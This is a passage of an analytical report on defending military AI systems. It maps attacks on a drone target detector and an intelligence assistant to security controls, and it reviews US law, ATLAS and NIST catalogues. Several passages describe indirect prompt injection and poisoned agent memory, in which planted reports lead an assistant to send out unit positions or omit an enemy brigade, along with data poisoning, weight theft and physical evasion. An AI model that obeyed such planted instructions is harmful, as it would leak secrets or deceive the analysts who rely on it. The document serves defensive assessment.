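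NIST's draft is at an early stage. It proposes nearly fifty more controls but hasn't yet written entries for them. A military owner would have to adapt even the finished version, because NIST assumes a moderate impact and its two use cases are predicting machine breakdowns and screening job applicants. Neither involves an opponent who controls the objects in front of a system's camera.

All of these documents are American. An ally that bought the detector would approve it under its own rules, and the American documents don't show whether Britain or NATO has a comparable table of attacks and controls.

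### Six attacks, row by row

An official could sketch a closer mapping by taking one attack at a time and sorting controls from DoD's lists by whether they prevent the attack, detect it, or limit the damage after it succeeds. As with the training attacks, these pairings aren't DoD's own.

| Attack | Prevents | Detects | Limits damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: an intruder relabels training photographs | Two-person approval, CM-5(4) | Log review, AU-6; integrity checks, SI-7(1) | Older copies of the dataset, CM-2(3) |
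| Detector: the enemy recovers the weights from a crashed drone | Encryption of stored data, SC-28(1) | Record of the loss, IR-5 | Replacing the model on other drones, IR-4 |
| Detector: a crew paints a pattern on a turret | None | Monitoring, SI-4, if the drone has a radio link | None |
| Assistant: a planted report tells it to send out unit positions | Least privilege, AC-6; limits on information flow, AC-4 | Automatic alerts, SI-4(12) | Response to spilled information, IR-9 |
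| Assistant: a user copies the model through repeated queries | None | Monitoring for unusual account use, AC-2(12) | Closing the account, AC-2(3) |
| Assistant: a planted report makes it omit a brigade | None | Training analysts to check the originals, AT-3 | None |

A control that is valuable against one attack can be useless against another. Encryption may stop an enemy from reading the model weights on a wrecked drone, but it won't stop an intruder who logs in with an engineer's password, because the server decrypts the files for him. Older copies of the dataset help only if the contractor made them before the intruder got in.

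The empty cells are the most useful part for an authorizing official. The listed controls give her at best a chance of noticing the painted turret, and only while the radio works. She can ask for something that isn't on the list, such as a thermal camera, or accept the risk in writing. DoD's tables would have given her about 120 controls for the same phase without showing how little protection there is against this attack.

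A filled cell can also mislead. "Least privilege" prevents the assistant from sending out positions only if someone has removed its access to the message tool for that task. An assessor might see that user accounts have sensible limits and tick the control without checking the tool. A good table would therefore state the condition under which each control works and leave room for a test result. Writing such rows takes judgement, and two assessors may well disagree about whether a control prevents an attack or only makes it harder.

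### Does AI need controls of its own?

Some people think that ordinary software controls are enough. They can argue that a model is a file on a computer, and that an intruder who wants to steal or alter it usually has to go through the same logins and suppliers as any other intruder. On this view, the wording of the SP 800-53 catalogue is broad enough to cover the remaining attacks. Least privilege applies to an AI agent as well as to an employee, and the catalogue already has an entry for differential privacy, SI-19(6). Separate controls for AI would cost money and give assessors a second rulebook to learn.

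NIST's outline gives this view some support. Five of its eleven sample controls are already in the standard moderate set. NIST adds explanations to all eleven and, for one, suggests how often to scan for vulnerabilities, but it doesn't change the wording of any requirement.

Kressel and colleagues argue that AI needs its own guidance because models often behave unpredictably and buyers have little or no way to judge the risk of a model that someone else trained. Assessors who take their criteria from conventional systems may therefore overlook threats specific to AI.

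Flaw remediation is harder for a trained model than for ordinary code. A programmer can repair a faulty line of code without changing the rest, but a detector that misses painted tanks has no faulty line to repair, and retraining it shifts weights throughout the model. Vulnerability scanning is also limited, because scanners look for known flaws listed in a public register, and backdoored weights won't be listed there. An organisation could therefore carry out both controls properly and remain open to attack.

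Defenders of the ordinary catalogue can answer that this is a problem with the tests. Kressel and colleagues themselves recommend existing SP 800-53 controls and say the assessment process can stay largely the same. NIST covers retraining under the existing control on impact analysis. It warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, and tells organisations to include that behaviour in the analysis.

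But assessors judge a system against the requirement and use the discussion only to interpret it. A contractor who had scanned the server but never photographed a painted vehicle could therefore claim to have met the control as written.

This objection is strongest for evasion, against which the catalogue offers little. It is much weaker for the theft of weights and for poisoning through a stolen account, which access and integrity controls address fairly directly. An owner could partly answer the objection with an existing NIST control, SA-15(1) on quality metrics, which lets an organisation define the standard a model must reach before deployment. For the detector, that standard could be a maximum share of painted tanks missed in a field test, which an assessor could check. NIST has left the larger question open and asks reviewers whether it should add controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

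### From statute to contract

Congress addressed AI security in two sections of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the secretary of defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put a department-wide policy in place. The policy must cover threats specific to AI, including model tampering, prompt injection and attacks through model files. It must also cover security throughout a system's life, recognised industry frameworks, standards for testing and monitoring, and staff training.

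The same section requires a review of the department's current practices and a report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps in existing security measures and assess the risks from AI software that staff use without authorization and from models made by companies in foreign countries of concern.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) is meant to reach the department's suppliers, whereas section 1512 binds the department itself. Section 1513 requires the secretary to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI that the department acquires. The framework must draw, as far as feasible, on NIST's 800 series, which includes SP 800-53. It must also extend existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which defence contractors show that they protect government data. The secretary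 must then amend the department's contracting rules (DFARS), or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework.

For the contractor that builds the detector, the framework would cover the weights, source code, training data and evaluation software. The contract would require the contractor to protect the labels. A small firm that only labels photographs for the contractor has no agreement with the department, so the law's definition doesn't cover it directly, and the contractor would probably have to pass the duty on to the firm.

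Congress wants the strictest requirements for the most capable systems, with protection similar to that of national security systems. It also wants those extra requirements, where feasible, to be "designed generally for all software systems", with room for components made specifically for AI, which is close to a compromise between the two sides of the dispute. When the secretary writes the contracting rules, he must also weigh the benefits of more security against how much it would slow AI development. A simple detector may therefore face looser requirements than a large language model, even though an enemy has more opportunities to deceive the detector.

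Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), a law firm commentary, suggests that these contract terms could become the usual standard outside defence as well, because the department buys so much. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity*, the firm also expects the Pentagon to consider NIST's new AI guidance when it writes the requirement. If that happens, NIST's voluntary overlays could become binding on contractors through section 1513. However, Congress set no deadline for the framework and asked only for a progress update within 180 days.

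### The deadlines and the suspended certification

It is unclear whether the department met either deadline in section 1512. In August, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as due in three weeks. The law requires the department to send the report to two committees but not to publish anything, so the report may exist but not be public.

On 31 August the department's chief information officer approved an instruction on AI-assisted software development. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the instruction refers to the 2025 tailoring guide for its AI security requirements. If a new department-wide policy had been in force since June, the instruction might have relied on that instead. This is only weak evidence that the deadline was missed, because the policy could have adopted the guide.

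The Washington Examiner reports that on 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II of CMMC, which was due to begin on 10 November, and started a review to reduce the burden on companies while preserving security. Phase I mostly let contractors assess themselves, but Phase II would have required many of them to get a certificate from an outside assessor. The suspension therefore delays independent checks on the servers where contractors keep training data and weights.

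It doesn't repeal section 1513. The secretary still has to develop the framework, and CMMC is only one of the schemes the law allows him to extend. But if he planned to add AI requirements to the outside assessments, he will have to wait for the review or find another way to put them into contracts.

Other rules may change the chain further. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that directs the CNSS, the committee responsible for CNSSI 1253, to issue policy on governing AI. In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reported a proposal for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

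The August instruction has given the tailoring guide some force. Parts of the department that develop proprietary software may use only formally approved AI tools whose makers followed the requirements "defined" in the guide. But the guide mostly offers controls to consider, so two officials could demand quite different sets of controls from the same supplier and each correctly say that theirs came from the guide.

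## When a catalogue counts as complete

An authorizing official who asks whether an attack catalogue is complete could mean any of four things. The catalogue is exhaustive if every possible attack has a class, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. It fits the record if an analyst can place every known incident in a class. It has settled if new reports no longer require new classes. It is fully answered if every attack in it has a control, somebody has evidence that the control works, and a named person has accepted the remaining risk.

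A catalogue can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose a ministry has sorted 200 incident reports into 12 classes with none left over, so its catalogue fits the record. Then an attack occurs that fits none of the 12 classes, so the catalogue was never exhaustive. If the ministry adds a thirteenth class and the next 100 reports all fit the existing classes, the catalogue may have settled, but it could still lack working controls for half its classes.

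### Deciding when to stop

Anyone compiling a taxonomy needs a rule for when to stop adding and dividing classes. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) proposed a set of such rules in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*. They surveyed 73 published taxonomies in computing and business and found no stated development method in over 40% of them.

Nickerson and colleagues define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, such as lifecycle phase. Each dimension has at least two values, and every object has exactly one value in each dimension. The builders work in rounds. In each round, they either examine some real objects for features that separate them or start from theory and look for objects that fit. They then check a list of ending conditions. When Nickerson and colleagues classified mobile phone applications, the first three applications gave them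 two dimensions. Because both dimensions were new, they had to do another round.

Eight of the conditions are objective, and builders choose which of them to use:

| Ending condition | What it means for an attack catalogue |
|---|---|
| The builders have examined all objects or a representative sample | They have studied all attacks, or a fair selection |
| They merged or split no object in the last round | No technique turned out to be two, and no two turned out to be one |
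| Every value has at least one object | No class is empty |
| They added no dimension or value in the last round | The latest reports needed no new class |
| They merged or split no dimension or value in the last round | The latest reports left the existing classes as they were |
| No dimension repeats another | "Phase" and "stage" don't both appear |
| No value repeats another in its dimension | "Evasion" and "model evasion" aren't separate classes |
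| No combination of values repeats another | The grid has only one cell for integrity attacks on training data |

The person compiling a catalogue can check the last three conditions at a desk. Examining a representative sample is much harder, because nobody has a full list of attacks to draw it from, and victims and intelligence services keep some attacks secret. A ministry can examine a representative sample of the incidents in its own file, but this shows only that the catalogue fits that file.

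A round without new classes is also weaker evidence of completeness than it seems. Suppose the last round covered 50 reports, drawn at random from all attacks, and none needed a new class. A sample of that size would still contain no example of a missing class that made up 5.8% of attacks one time in twenty, because 0.942⁵⁰ is about 0.05. Real reports aren't a random sample of attacks, either. If all 50 are academic papers on evasion, they will fit the evasion class and provide no evidence about the rest of the catalogue.

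The ban on empty classes is awkward for defence, since officials also want to know about attacks that nobody has carried out yet. Compilers can partly avoid the problem by counting red-team demonstrations as objects. The rule does allow empty combinations of values, and Nickerson and colleagues hoped that those in their taxonomy would suggest new applications to developers. Gaps in an attack catalogue can likewise suggest attacks, as the unmatched combinations in Howard and Longstaff's scheme do. If the disposal phase contains only thefts of weights, a tester might ask whether anyone could violate integrity there, perhaps by altering the detector on a discarded computer that the army later puts back into service.

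Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under four goals, which breaks the basic definition of a taxonomy because an object may have only one value in each dimension. If each goal is instead a separate yes-or-no dimension, the four goals plus phase, asset and attacker capability make seven dimensions. That is within the range of five to nine that Nickerson and colleagues mention as a possible test of whether a taxonomy is concise.

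Under the five subjective conditions, a taxonomy should be concise, separate objects well enough to be interesting, be comprehensive, allow additions, and explain something about the objects in it. "Comprehensive" can mean either that every known object has a place or that the taxonomy includes every dimension that matters. A catalogue could meet the first definition by classifying every incident by goal and phase, but still omit the access that the attacker needed. An official who wanted to know which access to cut off would find it incomplete.

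Nickerson and colleagues seek useful taxonomies rather than correct ones, which they say may be "moving targets". A compiler can use their thirteen conditions to decide when to stop for now. None of the conditions concerns controls, so a catalogue could meet them all and still be of little help in protecting a system.

### Why a list of techniques stays open

There is a general argument that no list of techniques can ever be complete:

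1. A catalogue contains only the techniques its compilers knew about when they finished it.
2. When a control blocks a listed technique, attackers look for another that it doesn't block, and some of them find one.
3. Owners keep adding functions to their systems, and some of these functions make new techniques possible.
4. Nobody can work out all of these techniques in advance.
5. At any time, therefore, some technique that works, or soon will, is missing from the list.

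There is good evidence that attackers adapt. One group, for example, got past 13 defences. Vassilev and colleagues attribute such failures partly to weak testing, because trying hard to break one's own invention is difficult and takes time.

New functions have also made new attack techniques possible. A planted report could not affect a language model until somebody connected the model to an archive. Security measures can have the same effect. Attackers began looking for ways around output restrictions after developers introduced them. DoD also warns of attacks on monitoring itself, using queries designed to make it more expensive.

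The claim that nobody can foresee every technique is harder to establish. Some modern cryptography has formal proofs of security under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues report that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have none. The lack of such proofs doesn't show that the number of techniques is unlimited. They also cite a finding that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Controls that only make the behaviour rarer therefore can't rule it out. The finding is weaker evidence that a catalogue of techniques can't be complete, because a thousand prompts with different wording may all use one technique.

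The argument is therefore more convincing for some systems than for others. It applies well to the assistant, which reads new material every day and may get new tools every few months. It would apply less well to the drone if the contractor stopped retraining the detector and nobody added functions. The enemy could then no longer develop new techniques from new functions, although it could still experiment with paint.

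The argument also depends on how finely the catalogue divides attacks. A list that counts each paint pattern as a separate technique will never be complete, but one that includes "a pattern on the vehicle's surface" as a technique already covers new patterns. Similarly, Chang and colleagues stop at subtechniques. They don't list the "procedures" below that level, which are the exact instructions and tools an attacker uses, because they consider them too numerous and too quick to change.

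### Broad classes and the class called "other"

One can reply that broad classes, unlike techniques, can cover every attack if they are defined by yes-or-no questions. For example, two questions sort all attacks on the detector into three classes: those that change its weights, those that leave the weights alone but change what the camera sees, and those that do neither. Any future technique would also fall into one of these classes.

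Attacks that change neither the model's weights nor its inputs form a catch-all class. They include jamming the radio link, copying the model and bribing the operator, which have almost nothing in common. Any catalogue can guarantee coverage by adding such a class, but the class doesn't help a contractor choose a control, a tester design a trial or an official decide what evidence to request.

Classes with proper definitions can also be too broad. Vassilev and colleagues added a fourth attacker goal, misuse, for generative systems. Their definition of an integrity violation, in which a system misperforms against its owner's objectives, arguably already covered a chatbot that gives a forbidden answer. But an engineer who read "integrity" might have tested only whether the answers were accurate, so the new class was useful even if it covered nothing new.

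Broad classes are most useful where a control works against every technique in the class. If the assistant has no message tool, it can't send anyone unit positions, however cleverly the enemy words the hidden instructions. An official can check such a control even if the list of techniques is two years old. A catalogue could therefore have a small, fixed set of routes into the system, with a list of techniques under each that compilers expect to extend. This helps less with the detector, which has to look at enemy tanks to do its job. Nobody can close the route that the painted turret uses, so the official still depends on the list of techniques for that route.

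### Estimating what two catalogues miss

Comparing two catalogues can give a rough estimate of how many known techniques are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in the next catch.

In this invented example, catalogue A lists 60 techniques, catalogue B lists 40, and 30 appear in both. Together they contain 60 + 40 − 30 = 70 different techniques. B includes 30 of A's 60, or half. If B's compilers were just as likely to find any other technique, they found half of all the techniques there were. Their 40 would then be half of the total:

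total ≈ (60 × 40) / 30 = 80

That suggests 80 techniques in all, of which 10 are in neither catalogue.

The calculation assumes that the compilers worked independently. Suppose instead that B's compilers copied 10 of the shared techniques from A and found only the other 30 themselves, 20 of which were also in A. The estimate rises to (60 × 30) / 20 = 90. The two catalogues still contain 70 techniques between them, so the estimated number missing from both doubles to 20. If B's compilers copied 20, the estimate is 120 and the number missing from both is 50. Ignoring copying makes the estimate too low because it treats copied techniques as independent finds.

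People who compile catalogues of attacks on AI borrow a good deal from one another. DoD derived its threats from ATLAS, so the overlap between the two catalogues is almost no evidence about what both lack. Compilers who work independently can have the same problem if they read the same public papers. They will find the well-known techniques but miss any that an intelligence service has kept secret.

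Differences in naming push the estimate the other way. If the two catalogues share 35 techniques but the analyst misses five because their names differ, the estimate comes out at 80 instead of about 69. Even a careful estimate covers only techniques that the compilers could have found at the time, not ones that attackers invent later.

### What compilers claim for their catalogues

Official compilers claim only limited coverage. DoD says the tables in its guide illustrate "some possible threat vectors" and are not a "wholistic, end all analysis" of threats or mitigations. It relies on ATLAS for "important parts" of what an attacker could target and refers readers to the ATLAS website for detail. An official therefore can't cite the guide as proof that a system's owner has considered every attack.

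Vassilev and colleagues likewise describe their taxonomy as a starting point that covers common classes of attack. They leave conventional attacks to other taxonomies and say it remains to be seen whether AI security involves anything important beyond attacks on models and conventional attacks. An organisation that uses one catalogue for each may therefore be wrong to assume that the two leave nothing out.

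Cisco, which sells security products, makes larger claims for its framework. Chang and colleagues present it as a way to classify "the full range of AI risks" and call it comprehensive in scope. They rate their own and other frameworks on seven features, including lifecycle scope, supply chain and multi-agent systems. Cisco's framework gets "yes" on all seven, while ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy get one "yes" each. But several of the features are also design principles of Cisco's framework, so the comparison favours catalogues that resemble it. They describe the framework's 19 objectives more cautiously, as covering the range of malicious goals "observed" so far, which is much easier to defend than a claim to cover every risk.

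The disclaimers are honest, but a reader can't tell from them how much is missing or where. They also leave much work for the secretary of defense, whom Congress directed in section 1513 to produce a framework covering all relevant aspects of security.

### A full matrix with a weak control

Controls can answer every attack in a catalogue even if the catalogue can't list every possible attack. Organisations often check this with a matrix that has a row for each attack and a column for each control. In the invented example below, testers tried each attack 100 times against each control meant to stop it, and the cells show how many attempts the control stopped.

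| Attack | Two-person approval | Encrypted storage | Input monitoring | No message tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling training photographs | 90 | – | – | – |
| Reading weights from a crashed drone | – | 95 | – | – |
| Painting a pattern on a turret | – | – | 4 | – |
| Planting a report to get unit positions sent out | – | – | 12 | 98 |

If the owner had filled in the matrix with ticks instead of numbers, every row would contain at least one tick and the matrix would show 100% coverage, even though input monitoring stops only 4 painted turrets in 100. This weakness is also hard to see in the average, since the best control in each row stops about 72% of attempts across the four attacks. An enemy who chose attacks at random would succeed 28% of the time, but one who had learned which control was weak would use paint every time and succeed 96% of the time.

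A second tick in the same row doesn't necessarily add much protection. Input monitoring also has a tick against the planted report, but it stops only 12 attempts in 100, so protection against this attack depends almost entirely on the assistant not having the message tool. If someone later restores the tool for convenience, the row will still have a tick and coverage will still be counted as 100%.

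Each cell should also give the test date and the system version tested, because a result for last spring's detector may not apply after the contractor has retrained it. An expert's opinion is better than a bare tick if the matrix labels it as an opinion.

Each row also needs an official to sign for the residual risk, however good the control is. DoD asks for enough evidence to support an official's "reasonable acceptance" of that risk, so a weak control doesn't automatically rule a system out. The painted turret's row could count as answered if the official had seen the 4 in the table, restricted the drone to missions on which a person also watches the video, and signed for the remaining risk.

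DoD also lets each of its organisations decide how much risk to tolerate in its AI systems. The same matrix could therefore satisfy an Army official but not her Navy counterpart, without either being wrong.

Because the official accepts the risk of the whole system, she also accepts the risk of attacks that nobody listed. The owner could give these attacks their own row, which would resemble the "other" class but contain plans for recovery, since those don't require anyone to know the technique in advance. For example, DoD notes that organisations can return to an earlier version of a model if they package it in a container, a self-contained bundle of software. The owner could also record there who may order this and how long it takes. If one technician needs an hour to reinstall the earlier detector on each of 40 drones, the official knows that an unlisted attack could keep part of the fleet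 on the ground for a working week.

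## How a catalogue is kept up to date

A recovery plan helps one unit survive an unlisted attack, but other units still need to be warned. Somebody has to describe the attack and add it to a catalogue. Controls against it then have to be chosen, and owners have to check the systems already in use. Several organisations share this work, and none manages all of it.

### From a report to a fielded system

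In a hypothetical case, a clerk deletes a planted report from the archive, but a week later the assistant still leaves the same enemy brigade out of its summaries. An engineer finds the hidden instructions in the notes the assistant keeps between sessions.

The unit's security team has to decide whether to tell anyone else. The network is classified, so the officials who decide what is secret must approve any description that leaves it. They might release an account of how the instructions survived but withhold the names of the archive and the brigade.

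MITRE accepts outside proposals for its ATLAS catalogue. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes new workflows for proposing techniques, mitigations and case studies. MITRE decides what to include and, since September 2025, has also graded the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

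Secrecy can distort a technique's maturity grade. If a ministry keeps an attack secret and a university later reproduces it in a laboratory, ATLAS will list the technique as feasible, although an enemy has already used it in war. The ATLAS website now has a maturity filter, and an assessor who selects only realized techniques would miss this one.

MITRE also has to decide whether to add a new entry or change an existing one. In September 2025 it added a technique called "AI Agent Context Poisoning", with "Memory" as a sub-technique, so it would now probably record the poisoned-notes attack as a case study under that heading. A year earlier, the attack might have needed its own entry. NIST makes separate decisions about its taxonomy, which may differ from MITRE's.

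| Stage | Who decides | The question in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The unit's security team and the officials who classify information | May a description leave the network? |
| Verification | MITRE, for ATLAS | Which grade does the evidence support? |
| Entry | MITRE for ATLAS, NIST for AI 100-2 | Is this a new technique or a new example of an old one? |
| Controls | The department's chief information officer for the guide, then each system's owner | Should the assistant erase its notes after every session? |
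| Reassessment | The authorizing official | Does the assistant need a new authorization? |

The last stage can take the longest. DoD doesn't apply its guide retroactively, but tells organisations with systems already in operation to use it in their annual review of controls and, where feasible, when they upgrade a system. The unit that found the poisoned notes may fix its assistant in a day, while the owner of a similar assistant elsewhere may do nothing until the annual review.

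### Release histories

ATLAS has grown quickly, especially since autumn 2025. The figures for October 2021 come from MITRE ATLAS's *October 2021* (2021), and those for November 2025 come from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI. The latest count comes from EC-Council, a company that trains and certifies security staff.

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
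|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 (version 2.2.0) | 30 | 17 | – | 15 |
| September 2025 (version 5.0.0) | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (version 5.1.0) | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| Summer 2026 | 170, probably both kinds together | | 35 | 57 |

EC-Council's figure of 170 ATLAS techniques may include sub-techniques, although EC-Council doesn't mention them. ATLAS had 140 techniques and sub-techniques combined in November 2025, so a combined total of 170 is plausible. The number of techniques alone would have had to double in less than a year to reach 170. EC-Council also calls all 57 case studies "real-world", although ATLAS includes red-team demonstrations as well as attacks by real adversaries.

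Much of the catalogue's growth concerns AI agents. MITRE developed the September 2025 additions with Zenity, an agent security company. The new techniques include changing an agent's configuration, collecting passwords from the documents it searches, and sending data out through its tools. According to Zenity, the first update of 2026 added further techniques for agents. The project behind much of this work began in 2024 and finished a phase in April 2026. Cunningham and Dotter credit it with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies.

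NIST revises its taxonomy less often. The first edition of AI 100-2 appeared in January 2024, despite being designated E2023. The second edition, E2025, followed about fifteen months later, on 24 March 2025, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025). The same page still listed E2025 in January 2026, and no later edition appears to be public.

The Defense Department issued the first version of its guide on 2 July 2024 and the second on 14 July 2025. The revision history lists mostly minor administrative edits and no new threats. The largest change was the addition of controls for assessing models. In July 2026, the online library of the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, listed the guide without a version number. The department's August 2026 instruction on AI-assisted software still refers to the 2025 guide, which suggests that there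 was no third version by then.

The guide has therefore fallen behind the catalogue it relies on. Version 5.0.0 of ATLAS had 112 techniques and sub-techniques, 15 of them new, so at most 97 existed when DoD issued the guide's second version. If the latest total is 170, at least 73 entries, or 43% of the catalogue, are newer than the guide. Some of these may only subdivide older techniques, but they also include the agent techniques added in September 2025, which matter a good deal for the assistant.

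### How long prompt injection took

The history of prompt injection shows how long it can take to catalogue a new attack. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in September 2022. Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro published a paper on the direct form that November, and Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form, which was used in the planted report, in February 2023. In August 2023, OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of the ten worst risks in web software, put prompt injection first in a similar list for language models.

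| Date | Step | Months since the attack got its name |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Willison names the attack | 0 |
| November 2022 | Paper on direct prompt injection | 2 |
| February 2023 | Paper on indirect prompt injection | 5 |
| August 2023 | OWASP's list | 11 |
| October 2023 | ATLAS entry | 13 |
| January 2024 | First edition of NIST AI 100-2 | 16 |
| July 2025 | Second version of the DoD guide, which names only "injection attacks" | 34 |
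| December 2025 | Section 1512 of the defence authorization act | 39 |

All the civilian catalogues had an entry for the attack within a year and a half. When DoD issued its second version, the attack had been in ATLAS for 21 months and in NIST's taxonomy for 18. The later delay therefore arose in turning available knowledge into defence guidance.

The word "injection" alone tells an assessor very little. Security staff have used "injection attacks" for decades to mean commands smuggled into ordinary software, such as a database query typed into a name field, and DoD also uses "data injection" for a form of poisoning. "Injection attacks" arguably includes prompt injection too, and DoD sends readers to ATLAS for details. But an assessor could still test the assistant's login page and database for smuggled commands, find no flaw and mark the threat as answered without ever planting a document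 in the archive.

More frequent catalogue releases would remove only part of the delay. MITRE ATLAS lists updates in 18 different months between June 2021 and October 2025, with gaps of one to seven months. An attack that MITRE confirmed at a random moment in that period would have waited an average of about two months for the next update. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, which cut the average wait to half a month.

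Suppose DoD revised its guide once a year and every system were reviewed once a year. After ATLAS listed an attack, it would take six months on average for the guide to include it and another six for a system's next review. Adding the wait for ATLAS itself brings the total to about 14 months on its old release schedule, or 12.5 with monthly releases. A system owner who reads ATLAS directly can skip the six-month wait for the guide, which saves far more time than the roughly 1.5 months gained from monthly releases.

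### Old names and old editions

Each update can also break earlier mappings. In September 2025, MITRE renamed the technique "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". An owner who had recorded controls under the old name would not find that name in the new edition. A permanent identifier solves this, because the owner can still look up the entry by its number.

An entry can keep its number while its meaning changes. The name "Plugin compromise" suggests that an attacker has taken over an add-on, while its replacement, "Tool invocation", suggests any attack that makes an agent use its tools, including tools that work as intended. An owner who vetted every add-on may have had a good control for the old entry but have none for the new one, even though the number in the mapping is still correct. The mapping should therefore record the catalogue's edition as well as the entry's number,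 so that someone can compare the two definitions.

When a catalogue splits an entry, a program can't reassign the matched controls either. In April 2026, ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary intrusions, split its tactic "Defense Evasion" in two. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) points users to transition guidance and a machine-readable list of changes. Anyone who matched a control to the old tactic still has to decide whether it belongs with one of the new tactics or both. The change may reach AI catalogues too, since 14 of the 16 tactics in the 2021 edition of MITRE's ATLAS came from ATT&CK.

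MITRE ATT&CK's *Version History* describes a numbering system in which the first number rises with each main release and the second with small corrections. MITRE also keeps the old editions online, so a ministry can look up what an entry meant on the day an official accepted the risk.

DoD's guide cites ATLAS "as amended", which refers to the current edition, and doesn't say which edition supplied its 23 deployment threats. The guide letters those threats in order instead of using ATLAS numbers, so "injection attacks" is 3.1.k and broken authentication is 3.1.l. If the next version of the guide inserted prompt injection after k, every later threat would move down a letter, and an old security plan that cited 3.1.l would refer to the wrong threat.

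Names also cause confusion outside the tables, as when NIST retitled its overlay project. The first edition of NIST's taxonomy had a class called "abuse", which is not among the four goals in the second edition. Vectra AI dates 14 new agent techniques to October 2025, while MITRE's own notes list 15 new entries for September. Both are probably describing the same additions.

Keeping a mapping current is manageable if it records the identifiers of the catalogue entries and the edition they came from. Suppose a mapping has 100 rows, and a new edition leaves 85 entries unchanged, renames nine, widens four and splits two. Software can update the nine names. A person needs to reconsider only the six rows whose meaning changed, and then add rows for new attacks. Without the identifiers and edition number, that person would have to reread all 100 rows.

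### Where the evidence comes from

Catalogues can only include attacks that somebody is willing to describe. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for contributing to ATLAS, including banks, security companies, a hospital operator and the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. No ministry or armed service is among them. An attack on a bank's chatbot will therefore probably appear in ATLAS sooner than an attack on a drone.

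Public incidents can prompt quick analysis. In February 2026, MITRE examined incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that carries out tasks without continuous human oversight. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, describes how the team matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that the attackers relied on. Blocking one can disrupt several different attacks. MITRE has also set up a faster kind of report for such events, but its analysts can only write one if they know that an event has happened.

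Red teams supply evidence about attacks that no enemy is known to have used. They can also repeat a secret attack on a harmless test system and publish the result. Vendors such as Zenity see many systems and have good reason to study new attacks, but they also benefit when customers worry about the attacks their products address. MITRE's grades help here by separating a vendor's demonstration from a real incident.

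Vulnerability databases work best for flaws in particular products. DoD expects scans to find flaws listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public register, and U.S. Cyber Command sends owners alerts listing the patches to install. If a library opens model files unsafely, the register can list the faulty versions and the owner can install a repaired one. Prompt injection exploits the way language models process text, so there is no single faulty version to replace.

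A shared catalogue can include even embarrassing incidents. MITRE CTID, the research centre that supports this work on ATLAS, has published a knowledge base of techniques used by insiders, with contributions from several sectors. A ministry has an additional reason not to publish an attack, because the enemy would then know it had been discovered. Analysts who find a planted report can watch for others like it as long as the enemy doesn't know they found it, but allies and contractors remain exposed in the meantime. A classified supplement to ATLAS, with the same identifiers, would let cleared officials share the attack without publishing it, though a contractor's uncleared staff still couldn't read it.

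Two bills would make some reporting compulsory or more systematic. The May 2026 subcommittee text of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposes a programme to report, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Defense Department. The programme would cover development, testing, procurement and operation, so it could apply to both the relabelled tank photographs and the poisoned notes. The provision was still a proposal in July, when Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) reported in *The NDAA* that negotiations over the act were under way.

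S. 5601, a Senate bill on AI contractors, would require suppliers to report known or suspected espionage, theft, sabotage or manipulation affecting their models, and to renew their security statements at least every 90 days. If something posed an acute risk to national security, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours, and the secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill on 29 September 2026 and that it went to the Armed Services Committee. In October it was still a proposal.

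The bill covers only companies with, or seeking, defence AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. A large firm that supplies the assistant would probably be covered. The detector's contractor might not be, even with a $150 million contract, if it built the model itself on a small research budget. An enemy could therefore poison the detector by attacking a supplier that has no duty to report under this bill.

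Neither bill, as these sources describe it, sends reports to MITRE or NIST. Congress and the department could learn about an attack within ten days while the public catalogues remained unchanged. The department could close this gap by assigning one office to decide, after each report, what it can safely pass on.

### Annual review or continuous authorization

An annual review gives people a fixed date by which to collect evidence and lets an assessor examine the system as a whole, but AI systems can change a great deal within a year. The department wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their release, so the assistant might run on three different models between reviews.

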